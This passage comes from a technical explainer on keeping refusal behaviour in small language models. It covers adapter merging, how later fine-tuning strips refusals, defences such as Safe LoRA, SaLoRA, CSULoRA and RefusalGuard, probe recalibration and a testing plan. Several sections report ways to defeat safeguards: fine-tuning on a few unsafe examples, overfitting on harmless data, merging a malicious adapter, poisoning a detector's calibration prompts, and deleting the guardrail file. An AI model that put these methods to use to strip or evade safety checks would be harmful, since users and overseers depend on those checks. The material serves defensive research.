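Multiplying B_m by A_m gives exactly the ΔW above. Two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter. The new adapter's multiplier must be 1 because its factors already include s_d and s_s.

If only one adapter covers a matrix, the other's weights there are set to zero. Paramkusham merged task adapters on the attention matrices with safety adapters on both the attention and MLP matrices. On Llama 3.2 1B, the merged adapter has about 22.5 million weights, including the zeros, and takes up 45 MB at 16 bits per weight. The merge took seconds on an ordinary processor and matched the intended update to within 3 parts in 10 million.

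### Why adding the factors separately is wrong

It is tempting to add the A matrices together and the B matrices together, because the result has the same size as the original adapters. Leaving out the multipliers, this gives

(B_d + λB_s)(A_d + λA_s) = B_d A_d + λB_d A_s + λB_s A_d + λ²B_s A_s

With λ = 0.5, the safety update gets a weight of 0.25, half what the developer intended. The two middle terms are worse because they pair one adapter's B with the other's A, combinations that no training run produced or tested.

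The cross terms are also arbitrary. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with B_d = 2, A_d = 3, B_s = 4 and A_s = 1. The correct merge is 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 8, while the faulty one is (2 + 2)(3 + 0.5) = 14. Reversing the signs of B_s and A_s leaves the safety adapter unchanged, because −4 × −1 = 4, so the correct merge is still 8. The faulty merge, however, becomes (2 − 2)(3 − 0.5) = 0. Two training runs could produce identical safety adapters whose factors have opposite signs, and the faulty merge would give different results for them.

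Common tools make this mistake easy. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* documents a library whose default "linear" method combines the A and B matrices separately. In PEFT, a widely used library for training adapters, the SVD variants work on the product of the factors and the other methods work on the factors themselves, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*. With any tool, a developer can multiply the merged factors for one layer and compare the result with the intended ΔW.

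Paramkusham made the same error in the first version of the preprint. That merge also dropped the safety adapter's MLP weights, about 70% of its total on Llama 3.2 1B. The second version, from September 2026, reports both merges, so readers can measure how much the error worsened the results.

### Four strategies on three small models

Paramkusham's experiment is the broadest test of these options on models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters. It used TinyLlama 1B, which has had no effective refusal training, and two models that already refuse well, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks came from three domains:

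- healthcare, with 9,502 medical exam and research questions
- law, with 15,000 questions about court decisions and contracts
- finance, with 15,000 financial questions and news sentences to classify

Each domain had a clean dataset and a perturbed one. In the perturbed dataset, about 60% of the examples contained a misleading statement, sometimes with shuffled answers or contradictory context. With four training strategies and three random seeds, this made 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 216 runs. Running and evaluating them took about 16 weeks on one consumer graphics card with 11 GB of memory.

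The attack success rate (ASR) comes from 200 HarmBench requests, asked directly, with the phrase rule described earlier as the judge. These are the averages after ordinary task training, with clean data before the slash and perturbed data after it:

| Model | ASR before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 1.000 | 0.970 / 0.968 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.998 / 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.015 | 0.118 / 0.070 | 0.022 / 0.022 | 0.043 / 0.033 |
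| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.085 | 0.133 / 0.120 | 0.102 / 0.068 | 0.112 / 0.153 |

Task training slightly weakened refusal in the two aligned models. Their ASR rose in 11 of 12 settings, by 0.033 on average, or about seven more of the 200 requests succeeding. The largest rise was on Gemma after clean healthcare training, from 3 successful requests to about 24. Perturbing the data had no consistent effect.

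The other three strategies tried to limit this loss, all with data from the preference dataset HH-RLHF:

1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) continued training the task adapter for one pass over 5,000 preference pairs.

2. Safety replay trained a new adapter on the task data mixed with up to 5,000 preferred responses.

3. Merging added a safety adapter, trained on 10,000 preferred responses, to the finished task adapter with λ = 0.5.

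The table gives the change relative to using the task adapter alone, averaged over domains and datasets. TruthfulQA measures whether a model favours true answers over common misconceptions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strategy | ASR, aligned models | Largest rise in one setting | ASR, TinyLlama | TruthfulQA, aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.001 | +0.013 | +0.005 | −0.002 |
| Safety replay | +0.096 | +0.447 | −0.053 | −0.005 |
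| Correct merge | +0.013 | +0.058 | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| Faulty merge | +0.091 | +0.295 | −0.012 | −0.001 |

None of these methods made the aligned models safer on average. DPO changed nothing because its loss never moved from its starting value, so this run is weak evidence against DPO itself. The learning rate was low, and Paramkusham drew the preference pairs from all of HH-RLHF instead of only its harmlessness subset. The reference model was also the base model without its task adapter, so the loss penalized the model for having learned the task.

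Replay raised ASR, and its effect was erratic. When Gemma was trained on clean finance data, three seeds gave ASRs of 0.020, 0.150 and 0.695, so a developer who trained once could have ended up with either an almost harmless adapter or one that answered most disallowed requests. For law and finance, the replay runs also used more than 60,000 task examples, over four times as many as the ordinary runs, so replay may not be the only cause of the increases there. But the largest increase, 0.447, was in healthcare, where both runs used the same 9,502 task examples. The replay run still took more training steps, because it had more data overall and smaller batches.

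The correct merge came closest to preserving refusal. The ASR rose by 0.036 on Gemma and fell by 0.010 on Llama, where it fell by 0.040 to 0.053 with the legal adapters. The merge also lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another 0.038, after healthcare and finance training had already lowered it by 0.056 to 0.069. Llama's TruthfulQA score barely changed.

Gemma's ASR rose by 0.120 with the faulty merge, more than three times the rise with the correct merge, even though the safety adapter had half the weight. The cross terms probably caused this, though the missing MLP part may have contributed.

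### The safety adapter that weakened refusal

Paramkusham also tested the safety adapters alone, at full strength and with no task adapter, and this explains much of what went wrong:

| Model | ASR before | ASR with the safety adapter alone |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 1.000 | 0.880 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.015 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.085 | 0.105 |

With the refusal adapter, Gemma answered 49 of the 200 requests instead of 3. Most of HH-RLHF's preferred responses are helpful answers, so the adapter mainly learned to answer. TinyLlama refused nothing to begin with, so it could still learn something from the refusals among those responses. Gemma already refused nearly all the requests, so the adapter could reduce its refusals by much more than it could increase them.

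The experiment is strong evidence against using general preference data as safety data for a model that already refuses. It provides little evidence about merging a refusal adapter, because Paramkusham never merged one. An adapter trained on real refusals, like those of Mou and colleagues, might have lowered the ASR after merging or damaged task performance. Paramkusham also tried only λ = 0.5, and the phrase rule can count a useless reply as a successful attack.

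There is no reason to merge the safety adapter if it doesn't lower the attack success rate (ASR) by itself. Testing this on a few hundred disallowed requests takes minutes.

### Adding a safety vector after task training

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, obtained the safety update without training a refusal adapter. They made a deliberately unsafe copy of an aligned model and subtracted its weights from the original's. The difference, δ_safe, is called a safety vector. Their method, RESTA, adds it to the model after task training:

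θ_restored = θ_task + γ δ_safe

The method assumes that task training adds a useful change δ_task to the weights and also subtracts μδ_safe, a multiple of the safety vector. Adding back γδ_safe leaves a loss of (μ − γ)δ_safe, which is zero when γ = μ. Nobody knows μ in advance, and the researchers used γ = 0.5 for all their tasks.

RESTA reduced harmful responses from Llama 2 7B Chat after the model was trained for code, mathematics and instructions in three languages. Averaged over these tasks and three safety tests, harmful responses fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models trained with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned ones, and the models kept most of their task performance. In several cases it helped to first set a random 30% of the task update's values to zero and divide the rest by 0.7.

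Adding the vector to every layer can slightly reduce the model's ability. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.1% on an instruction-following test after task training, 77.4% after RESTA, which adds the vector to every layer, and 78.3% when the researchers merged safety weights into selected layers only.

A safety vector restores refusals that the model had before task training. The bank's base model never refused to recommend a fund, so the bank needs an adapter trained on its own rule instead. Bhardwaj and colleagues' test set has a category for financial advice, but its example questions are mostly about exploiting loopholes.

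### Merging adapters trained on refusals

Ham and colleagues merged an adapter that had learned real refusals with an arithmetic adapter by averaging their updates, so each acted at half strength. They trained the refusal adapter on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with answers, because with refusals alone it refused everything. It was not quite an ordinary refusal adapter, since they trained it on a version of the model whose refusals they had switched off.

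They also tried removing the part of the refusal update that overlaps with the task. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions that span the task adapter's outputs, the projected refusal update is

ΔW′_s = (I − cQQᵀ)ΔW_s

where c sets how much of the overlap to remove. The results are for Llama 3 8B, with harmful answers in a tenth of the task data. "Protected" means that a separate defence limited what the task adapter could learn from those answers.

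| Version | Harmful responses, % | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|
| Task adapter alone | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| Averaged with refusal adapter | 9.6 | 67.3 |
| Averaged after projection | 21.8 | 56.6 |
| Protected task adapter alone | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| Averaged with refusal adapter | 4.7 | 74.0 |
| Averaged after projection | 8.4 | 77.5 |

Plain averaging worked well in both cases, removing most harmful responses while lowering the arithmetic score by about one point. Projection improved arithmetic only when the task adapter was protected, and it made the model less safe in both cases. Ham and colleagues explain that an unprotected task adapter has learned harmful behaviour, which projection then preserves as part of the task. This explains the extra harmful responses, but not the drop of more than ten points in arithmetic.

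On Qwen3 4B, the smallest model tested, the protected and projected version reduced harmful responses from 72.2% to 5.5% and left arithmetic accuracy at about 80%.

### A merge on a 1-billion-parameter model

The closest test on a model below 4 billion parameters had a much worse outcome. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B. They trained one to refuse, using about 262,000 WildJailbreak examples. They trained the other to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, using about 9,000 examples. They then merged the two models with equal weights, using four different methods.

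Linear merging averages the weights, and SLERP averages them along an arc, which made almost no difference here. TIES discards small changes and, where the two models moved a weight in opposite directions, keeps the direction with the larger total change. DARE-TIES first drops changes at random and enlarges the rest. The results are in percent:

| Model | Prompts graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Benign prompts answered |
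|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All the merged models still refused disallowed requests, but none could still do the grading task. Random grading would be right about 25% of the time, so the merged models were probably failing to give a grade at all rather than grading badly.

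Two updates are expected to interfere when they point in similar or opposite directions, but this usual warning sign was absent here. In *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025) found some support for the expectation on GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters). They added pairs of rank-4 adapters for mathematics, medicine and finance, and compared each sum with one adapter trained on both datasets. The sum predicted the test text worse as the updates overlapped more. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9% lower than with joint training for the least similar pair and 28% higher for the most similar. Adding all three adapters made it 50% higher. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, and none of the adapters taught refusal.

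In the Gemma merges, the refusal and grading updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal update was four to five times as large in every layer. TIES resolved 73.5% of the conflicts over direction in favor of the refusal update. Perpendicular weight updates can still both change the model's output for the same prompt, and the larger one can then determine what the model writes.

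Choudhary and colleagues repeated the merges with a refusal model trained on only 9,000 examples. The linear merge still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly, and its jailbreak refusal rate fell to 58.8%. DARE-TIES reversed the earlier outcome, grading 20.0% correctly but refusing only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The amount of refusal data therefore affects the result, but matching the amounts of data did not restore task performance.

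This experiment was a harsh test, partly because the equal weights halved the grading update, whereas Paramkusham's merge leaves the task adapter at full strength. The task also required the model to respond with a grade to harmful prompts, which the other model had been trained to refuse. The bank's questions about loans would conflict with its refusal training much less often. Both models were full fine-tunes, so the result may not carry over to LoRA adapters. None of these experiments merged a LoRA adapter trained on refusals with a task adapter on a model below 4 billion parameters.

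Until someone does, the developer of a small model has to find λ by trial and error. Paramkusham suggests trying 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Each merge takes seconds, so nearly all the work is measuring task accuracy, the ASR and the share of benign look-alikes answered at each value. The developer can pick a starting value by first comparing the sizes of the two updates. If the refusal update is four times as large as the task update, λ = 0.25 makes them equal in size. If no value preserves both the task and the refusals, the developer can retrain the refusal adapter with the task adapter switched on.

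## What later fine-tuning does to refusal

Deployers often train a model again after its guardrail is working. The bank, for example, might train its assistant to answer questions about new products. Further training can weaken the base model's existing refusals and disrupt a detector that reads the model's internal states. The size of the loss depends mainly on whether the new training data contains unsafe answers.

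### Harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could remove a model's refusals, and that ordinary harmless datasets could weaken them too. A few harmful examples can still remove refusals in current small models, but whether harmless data weakens them depends on the model and how it is trained.

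*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, no longer refused a request for bomb-making instructions after LoRA training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for newer, smaller models on the same dataset. One pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples raised Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 82% to 95% and lowered Qwen3 4B's from 100% to 99%. The test included no permitted requests, so Llama 3.2 3B may just have become more cautious about everything.

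Other results fall between these two. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of harmless data on refusal varied with the dataset and training settings. Paramkusham's task adapters weakened refusal only slightly in models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters.

The survey also tested a deliberate attack that relies on heavily overfitting a model to harmless data. The attack cut refusal from 74% to 6% on Llama 3.2 3B and from 100% to 22% on Qwen3 4B. A company that fine-tunes models for customers therefore has to monitor the training run as well as screen the data for harmful text.

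### Data with unsafe answers

A small share of unsafe answers does far more damage. The table combines results from the survey, *CSULoRA* and *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026), all for models trained with ordinary LoRA.

| Model | Unsafe training examples | ASR before, % | ASR after, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10, with no other data | Not given | 72 | Asif and Amiri |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 of 20,000 | 2.7 | 60.6 | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues |
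| Gemma 3 4B | 1,000 of 20,000 | 2.5 | 48.9 | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 250 of about 5,000 | 18 | 96 | Li and colleagues (survey) |
| Qwen3 4B | 250 of about 5,000 | 0 | 94 | Li and colleagues (survey) |

The two Llama 3.2 3B rows differ even before training, at 2.7% and 18%, so the test prompts and the method of counting refusals affect the results. The unsafe examples also came from different collections. Still, in every row where unsafe answers made up about 5% of the training data, the model went from refusing most harmful requests to answering about half or more.

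Larger models are no better at retaining refusal after fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples each. The models refused 91% to 100% of harmful requests before training and at most 6% afterwards. With full fine-tuning, the refusal rate fell from at least 93% to at most 9% for the first-generation Gemma 2B, and from at least 99% to 1% for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

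The bank is unlikely to train on bomb recipes, but if it trains on old customer chats, some may contain investment advice that its policy forbids. Nobody has measured how few such chats would undo a refusal adapter trained on a business rule. The figures for general harms suggest the number could be small, so the bank should search the chats for forbidden advice before training on them.

### Refusal decided in the first few tokens

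*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) proposes one explanation, that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. A model learns in pretraining to continue a text in the way it started, so a response that opens with "I can't" easily becomes a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, first" just as easily becomes an answer.

A small change can then have a large effect. Suppose a model starts a refusal with probability 0.95 and an answer with probability 0.05, which gives odds of 19 to 1 for refusal. If further training raises the answer's score by 3.4 relative to the refusal's, without changing the model's learned information about the request, it divides those odds by about 30, and the probability of a refusal falls to 0.39.

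This would also explain how harmless data can weaken refusal. Nearly every example in a task dataset begins with a direct answer, so training on it makes direct openings more likely, and some of that change carries over to disallowed requests. Kim and Kim's results on stock openings fit this account, but they did not fine-tune their models again, so it is unknown whether rationale-only refusals would survive later training better.

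### Refusal concentrated in certain layers

Another explanation is that refusal depends mostly on a few layers, so damaging those layers is enough to remove it. Two studies from 2026 looked for these layers in different ways.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, swapped weights between models. They took two pairs of models, one based on Qwen with 7 billion parameters and one on Llama with 8 billion. Each pair had the same architecture, but only one model in it had been trained to refuse. The researchers copied parts of that model into the other and read every response themselves. Most of their tests used 30 prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. For the Qwen pair, they repeated the tests with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts:

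| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLP, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |
| Both kinds, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Both kinds, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

The MLP weights accounted for far more refusal than the attention weights, and for more over-refusal. This may be partly because the MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B have about four times as many weights as the attention blocks.

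The researchers then added MLP weights four layers at a time, choosing the most useful group at each step. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two model pairs and three test sets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on the Llama pair those layers alone produced only two, zero and one refusals out of 30. In two of the six searches, they tied with other groups on refusals, and the researchers chose them because they gave more safe responses that were not refusals. On the larger Qwen test, they produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for the next-best group.

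Adding more layers also didn't steadily increase refusal. On one test of the Qwen pair, adding six of the seven layer groups led to 24 refusals out of 30, while adding all seven led to 19 and also increased refusals of benign prompts.

Lee and colleagues started from damaged models instead. They ran each model alongside its undamaged original on the same text, and at one layer they replaced the damaged model's internal states with the original's. If refusal returned, the layers above that point could still produce it given the right input. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, replacing the states at layer 12 restored almost no refusal, while replacing them at layer 15 brought refusal back to between 77% and 91%.

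This result suggests defending a model by freezing the layers up to the recovery point, so that training can't change them. The researchers froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama and repeated the harmful training, then did the same on the other five models at their own recovery points. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused.

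| Model | Unsafe examples | Nothing frozen | Layers up to recovery point frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 |
| All six models | 100 | 0–6 | 0–3 | 0–7 |

Freezing layers worked when fine-tuning used a handful of unsafe examples but failed completely when it used a hundred. On Llama, the recovery point moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, so training had suppressed refusal in a different way in the unfrozen layers. Earlier work had identified other middle layers as important for safety, but with those frozen, Gemma 2B refused 12% to 19% of requests and Phi-3-mini refused at most 5%.

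Freezing still helps when harmful examples get into the training data by accident. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, the frozen Llama kept refusing 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned its task. When 15% was harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing also made some responses milder even where refusals disappeared. Across the six models, 30% of responses with frozen layers contained no refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama Guard, compared with 7% without freezing. Many of these responses warned that the request was illegal or unethical.

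The two studies agree only in part about where refusal sits. On Llama 3.1 8B, both point to the first half of the network. Copying the first half of the layers produced more refusals than copying the second half on two of three tests and the same number on the third. The recovery point was layer 15 of 32, which is also consistent with layers 8 to 11 being important, because replacing the states at layer 15 undoes all the damage up to that layer. In the Qwen models, by contrast, the second half of the layers carried more refusal in the larger weight-swapping test, and the recovery point of Qwen2.5 14B was layer 31 of 48.

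Zong and colleagues suggest that refusal is so fragile because it is concentrated in a few layers, and that developers should spread it more widely. But Lee and colleagues removed nearly all refusals with adapters trained on the attention matrices alone, which carried little refusal in the weight-swapping study. Training can evidently suppress a behaviour without changing the weights that store it, so restricting a task adapter to "unimportant" layers or matrices is no substitute for testing it.

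### Four ways to protect refusal

Several methods limit a task adapter's effect on refusal without freezing whole layers. They all assume that the directions that matter for refusal can be found in advance.

**Safe LoRA**, which Hsu, Tsai and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects a finished adapter. It compares the aligned model with the pretrained model it came from:

V = W_aligned − W_base

V shows how instruction and safety training changed each matrix. Where an adapter's update ΔW departs too far from the directions in V, the method replaces it with its projection onto them:

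ΔW′ = PΔW

Here P is a projection matrix computed from V, and a threshold determines which layers need correcting. The projection discards everything the adapter learned outside those directions, including anything useful. It also requires the pretrained model, which some developers do not release.

**SaLoRA** acts during training. The developer runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model and finds the main directions of each layer's outputs. If the columns of U are those directions, a fixed matrix removes them from whatever the adapter adds:

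C = I − UUᵀ

ΔW = CBA

For example, if the only protected direction is the first coordinate, an adapter output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). SaLoRA also initializes A and B with values suited to the task and subtracts the resulting update from the base weights, so the model initially behaves as before. SaLoRA doesn't need the pretrained model.

**CSULoRA** corrects a finished adapter, like Safe LoRA, but shrinks the suspicious parts instead of deleting them. It uses V to find the main directions for both the inputs and the outputs of each matrix, then splits the update into four parts. One part lies within both sets of directions, two lie within only one set, and the last lies outside both. The method keeps the first part whole and multiplies each of the others by

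γ = 1/(1 + E/E_ref)

where E is the part's energy, the sum of its squared weights. The reference E_ref is the energy of the fully aligned part plus 5% of the total. Suppose the four parts have energies of 4, 2, 2 and 8. Then E_ref is 4 + 0.8 = 4.8, the two mixed parts keep 71% of their strength, and the outside part keeps 38%. If nearly the whole update lay outside, it would keep about 5%. The result is then compressed back to the adapter's original rank, so the app can load it like any other adapter.

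**RefusalGuard** replaces LoRA with small trained edits to the model's internal states. Asif and Amiri first find a set of directions that the aligned model uses for refusal. During training, they penalize edits along those directions:

L = L_task + λ‖P_ref(h̃ − h)‖²

In this formula, h and h̃ are the internal state before and after the edit, P_ref projects onto the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The adapter can change the state freely in every other direction.

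### Results with harmless and harmful data

The survey tested SaLoRA on both kinds of data. These are refusal rates, in percent, on 100 harmful requests:

| Model | Before training | Harmless data: LoRA | Harmless data: SaLoRA | 5% unsafe data: LoRA | 5% unsafe data: SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 95 | 99 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 6 | 12 |

SaLoRA raised Llama's refusal rate from 82% to 99% after harmless training, but ordinary LoRA accounts for most of that rise, and SaLoRA added only four refusals per 100 requests. When 5% of the training data was unsafe, the attack success rate was still 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen. SaLoRA may help prevent small accidental losses of refusal, but it does not defend against unsafe training examples.

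Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared the adapter methods after training on data that was 5% unsafe. The utility score measures how well a model follows detailed instructions, the skill being trained. RESTA is the safety-vector method described earlier.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: ASR, % | Utility, % | Gemma 3 4B: ASR, % | Utility, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
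| LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| RESTA | 5.2 | 66.5 | 6.5 | 63.6 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA was the only method that lowered the attack success rate (ASR) below its starting value on both models. It kept more than half of Llama's utility gain and all of Gemma's. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but had no effect on Llama, which fits the criticism in *SaLoRA* that Safe LoRA's performance depends on its settings.

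The evidence for CSULoRA is still limited. Its results come from one training run per model and one set of direct requests, with refusals counted by phrase matching. The method also assumes that V is specific to safety, but Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of the same difference strengthened mathematics updates as well as unsafe ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from weakening the adapter in general. A comparison with an adapter scaled down by the same amount would help to settle this.

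Lee and colleagues also found that a repair can depend on how the adapter was trained. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the two largest directions of a harmful update restored 99% of the original refusal rate when the adapter covered only the attention matrices and was trained for three passes. Extending the adapter to the MLP matrices lowered this to 74%, and training for eight passes lowered it to 35%. The repair restored nothing against an attacker who knew about it. The CSULoRA adapters also covered only the attention matrices and were trained for three passes.

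RefusalGuard has the best results on a model below 3 billion parameters. After training on ten harmful examples, Gemma 2 2B had an attack success rate on AdvBench of 72% with LoRA, 18% with the strongest alternative and 2% with RefusalGuard. But in the same paper, 19% of the AdvBench responses with RefusalGuard received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating, compared with 64% with LoRA. The 2% and 19% figures must use different definitions of a successful attack, and the true rate of unsafe responses may be closer to 19% than to 2%. With RefusalGuard, the model also scored 55% on GSM8K arithmetic, 10 points lower than with LoRA.

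All four methods protect refusals that the model already has, which don't include the bank's rule on investment advice. The bank could first merge its refusal adapter into the base model and treat the result as the aligned model. SaLoRA's 300 prompts could then be requests for fund recommendations, and V would include the refusal adapter's update. Nobody has tested this. It would be simpler to keep the refusal adapter separate and frozen, train the new task adapter with the refusal adapter switched on, and repeat the refusal tests afterwards. Later training can't alter the frozen adapter's weights, though it can change the internal states that the adapter acts on.

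### Detectors after the base model changes

The same changes in internal states can disrupt a detector. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognize harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then updated the base model without changing the probes or their thresholds.

Between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, the probe's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, but its AUC fell by less than 0.006. This can happen because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but many benign prompts may now exceed the old threshold.

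The probe's false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests on public model updates. It fell sharply in one test, when Mistral 7B Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was the only model tested below 7 billion. After an update to that model, the probe's overall false-positive rate hardly changed, but it flagged twice as many of the harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones.

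The researchers also trained LoRA adapters on the pretrained Mistral 7B, one with general instructions and two with safety data. The table shows the factor by which the false-positive rate typically missed its 1% target, averaged over the model's layers. The last entry is a 95% range.

| Adapter's training data | 25 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
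| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 13.6 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.4 | 4.6 | 4.9–7.8 |

The error was largest after only 25 steps for all three datasets, and the safety-trained adapters increased it much more than the general one did. At the probe's usual layer, the probe caught a larger share of harmful prompts in all nine runs, so the errors there were false alarms, not missed detections. The HH-RLHF conversations contained some of the test prompts, so PKU-SafeRLHF provides cleaner evidence. The internal states had also moved furthest after 25 steps. They then partly moved back, but it isn't clear why.

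This matters for any design that combines a probe with a refusal adapter, because the refusal adapter is itself safety-trained. If the developer calibrates the probe on the base model and then leaves the adapter on all the time, the probe could start blocking a large share of ordinary requests, even if the adapter's training run was short.

The remedy is cheap. In nine tests, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target, without any new labels. In practice, the developer should:

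1. Store at least 1,000 benign prompts that resemble real traffic. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten determine the threshold, so 5,000 would give a steadier result.
2. After every change to the base model or to an adapter that is on when the probe runs, score the stored prompts again and reset the threshold.
3. Test the probe on labelled disallowed requests, because resetting the threshold fixes false alarms but can't restore lost detection. If the probe now catches too few, retrain it.
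4. Check the stored prompts and restrict who can edit them. When Shire and Kim replaced just 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful requests.

The developer can avoid the problem by running the probe with all adapters off. The base model then produces the same states as when the probe was calibrated, but the prompt needs a second pass whenever the answer requires an adapter. A gate that reads the same states needs the same precaution after an update.

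### Anyone who holds the weights can remove the module

Anyone who holds the weights can disable a separate module by deleting the adapter file or starting the model without it. The base model then answers as it would without the module. A detector is just as easy to bypass, because it does nothing unless the app runs it. The ability to switch the module off is part of the design, because it also protects ordinary answers.

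Merging the adapter into the weights removes the separate file but adds little security. If the original base model is public, anyone can download it instead. If it isn't, they can still train the merged model further, with the effects described above. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive further training. One of these, TAR, aims to withstand hundreds of training steps, according to Lee and colleagues. TAR works on the model's own weights, so it can't protect a separate module that someone leaves out.

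For an open model, a guardrail module sets the default behaviour. It helps deployers who want the model to refuse and protects their users from accidents, but it does not stop someone who wants to remove the refusals. A developer deciding whether to release a model should judge the risk by what the base model does without the module.

On a locked device, the module can actually restrict users, because they can send text but can't choose which files run. The lock has to cover every part that affects refusal, including the base model, the adapter, the detector's threshold and the code that switches the adapter on. The app can check a digital signature on each of these and stop if one is missing or altered. Someone who breaks the device's protection and copies the files can change or remove the module as freely as the user of an open model.

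The lock should also cover task adapters from other developers. In one of the survey's attacks, merging a malicious adapter with an ordinary task adapter cut Qwen3 4B's refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks from at least 98% to about 10%. Task accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, so the merged model would have passed a check of task performance alone.

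## Testing whether the module works

A developer testing a guardrail module needs to check whether the model refuses requests the policy disallows and handles all other requests as well as it did before. Both results depend on the choice of test prompts and on who or what labels the responses.

### A test plan

The developer should run these tests in order, on the base model alone and then with the module. The first test takes minutes, so a module that fails it can go back to training before anyone spends time on the rest.

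1. Ask directly for what the policy disallows, using at least 200 requests from the categories held out of training, such as the bank's questions about pensions.
2. Disguise the requests in ways that the training data did not include. A developer who trained on WildJailbreak should take these prompts from somewhere else.
3. Ask benign look-alikes, such as which of two funds has the higher fees.
4. Run the tasks the assistant is for, along with a sample of real permitted requests, and compare the answers with the base model's.
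5. Quantize the model as the phone will run it, and repeat steps 1 to 4. Repeat them again after every merge and every update to the base model or an adapter.

Step 2 uses unfamiliar disguises because resistance to one kind of attack carries over only partly to others. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against one automated attack. That attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, but the improvement was smaller for attacks that worked differently.

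### What the benchmarks contain

Five public benchmarks recur in work on refusal modules:

| Benchmark | Contents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful requests, 110 of them with images | Share of requests the model attempts |
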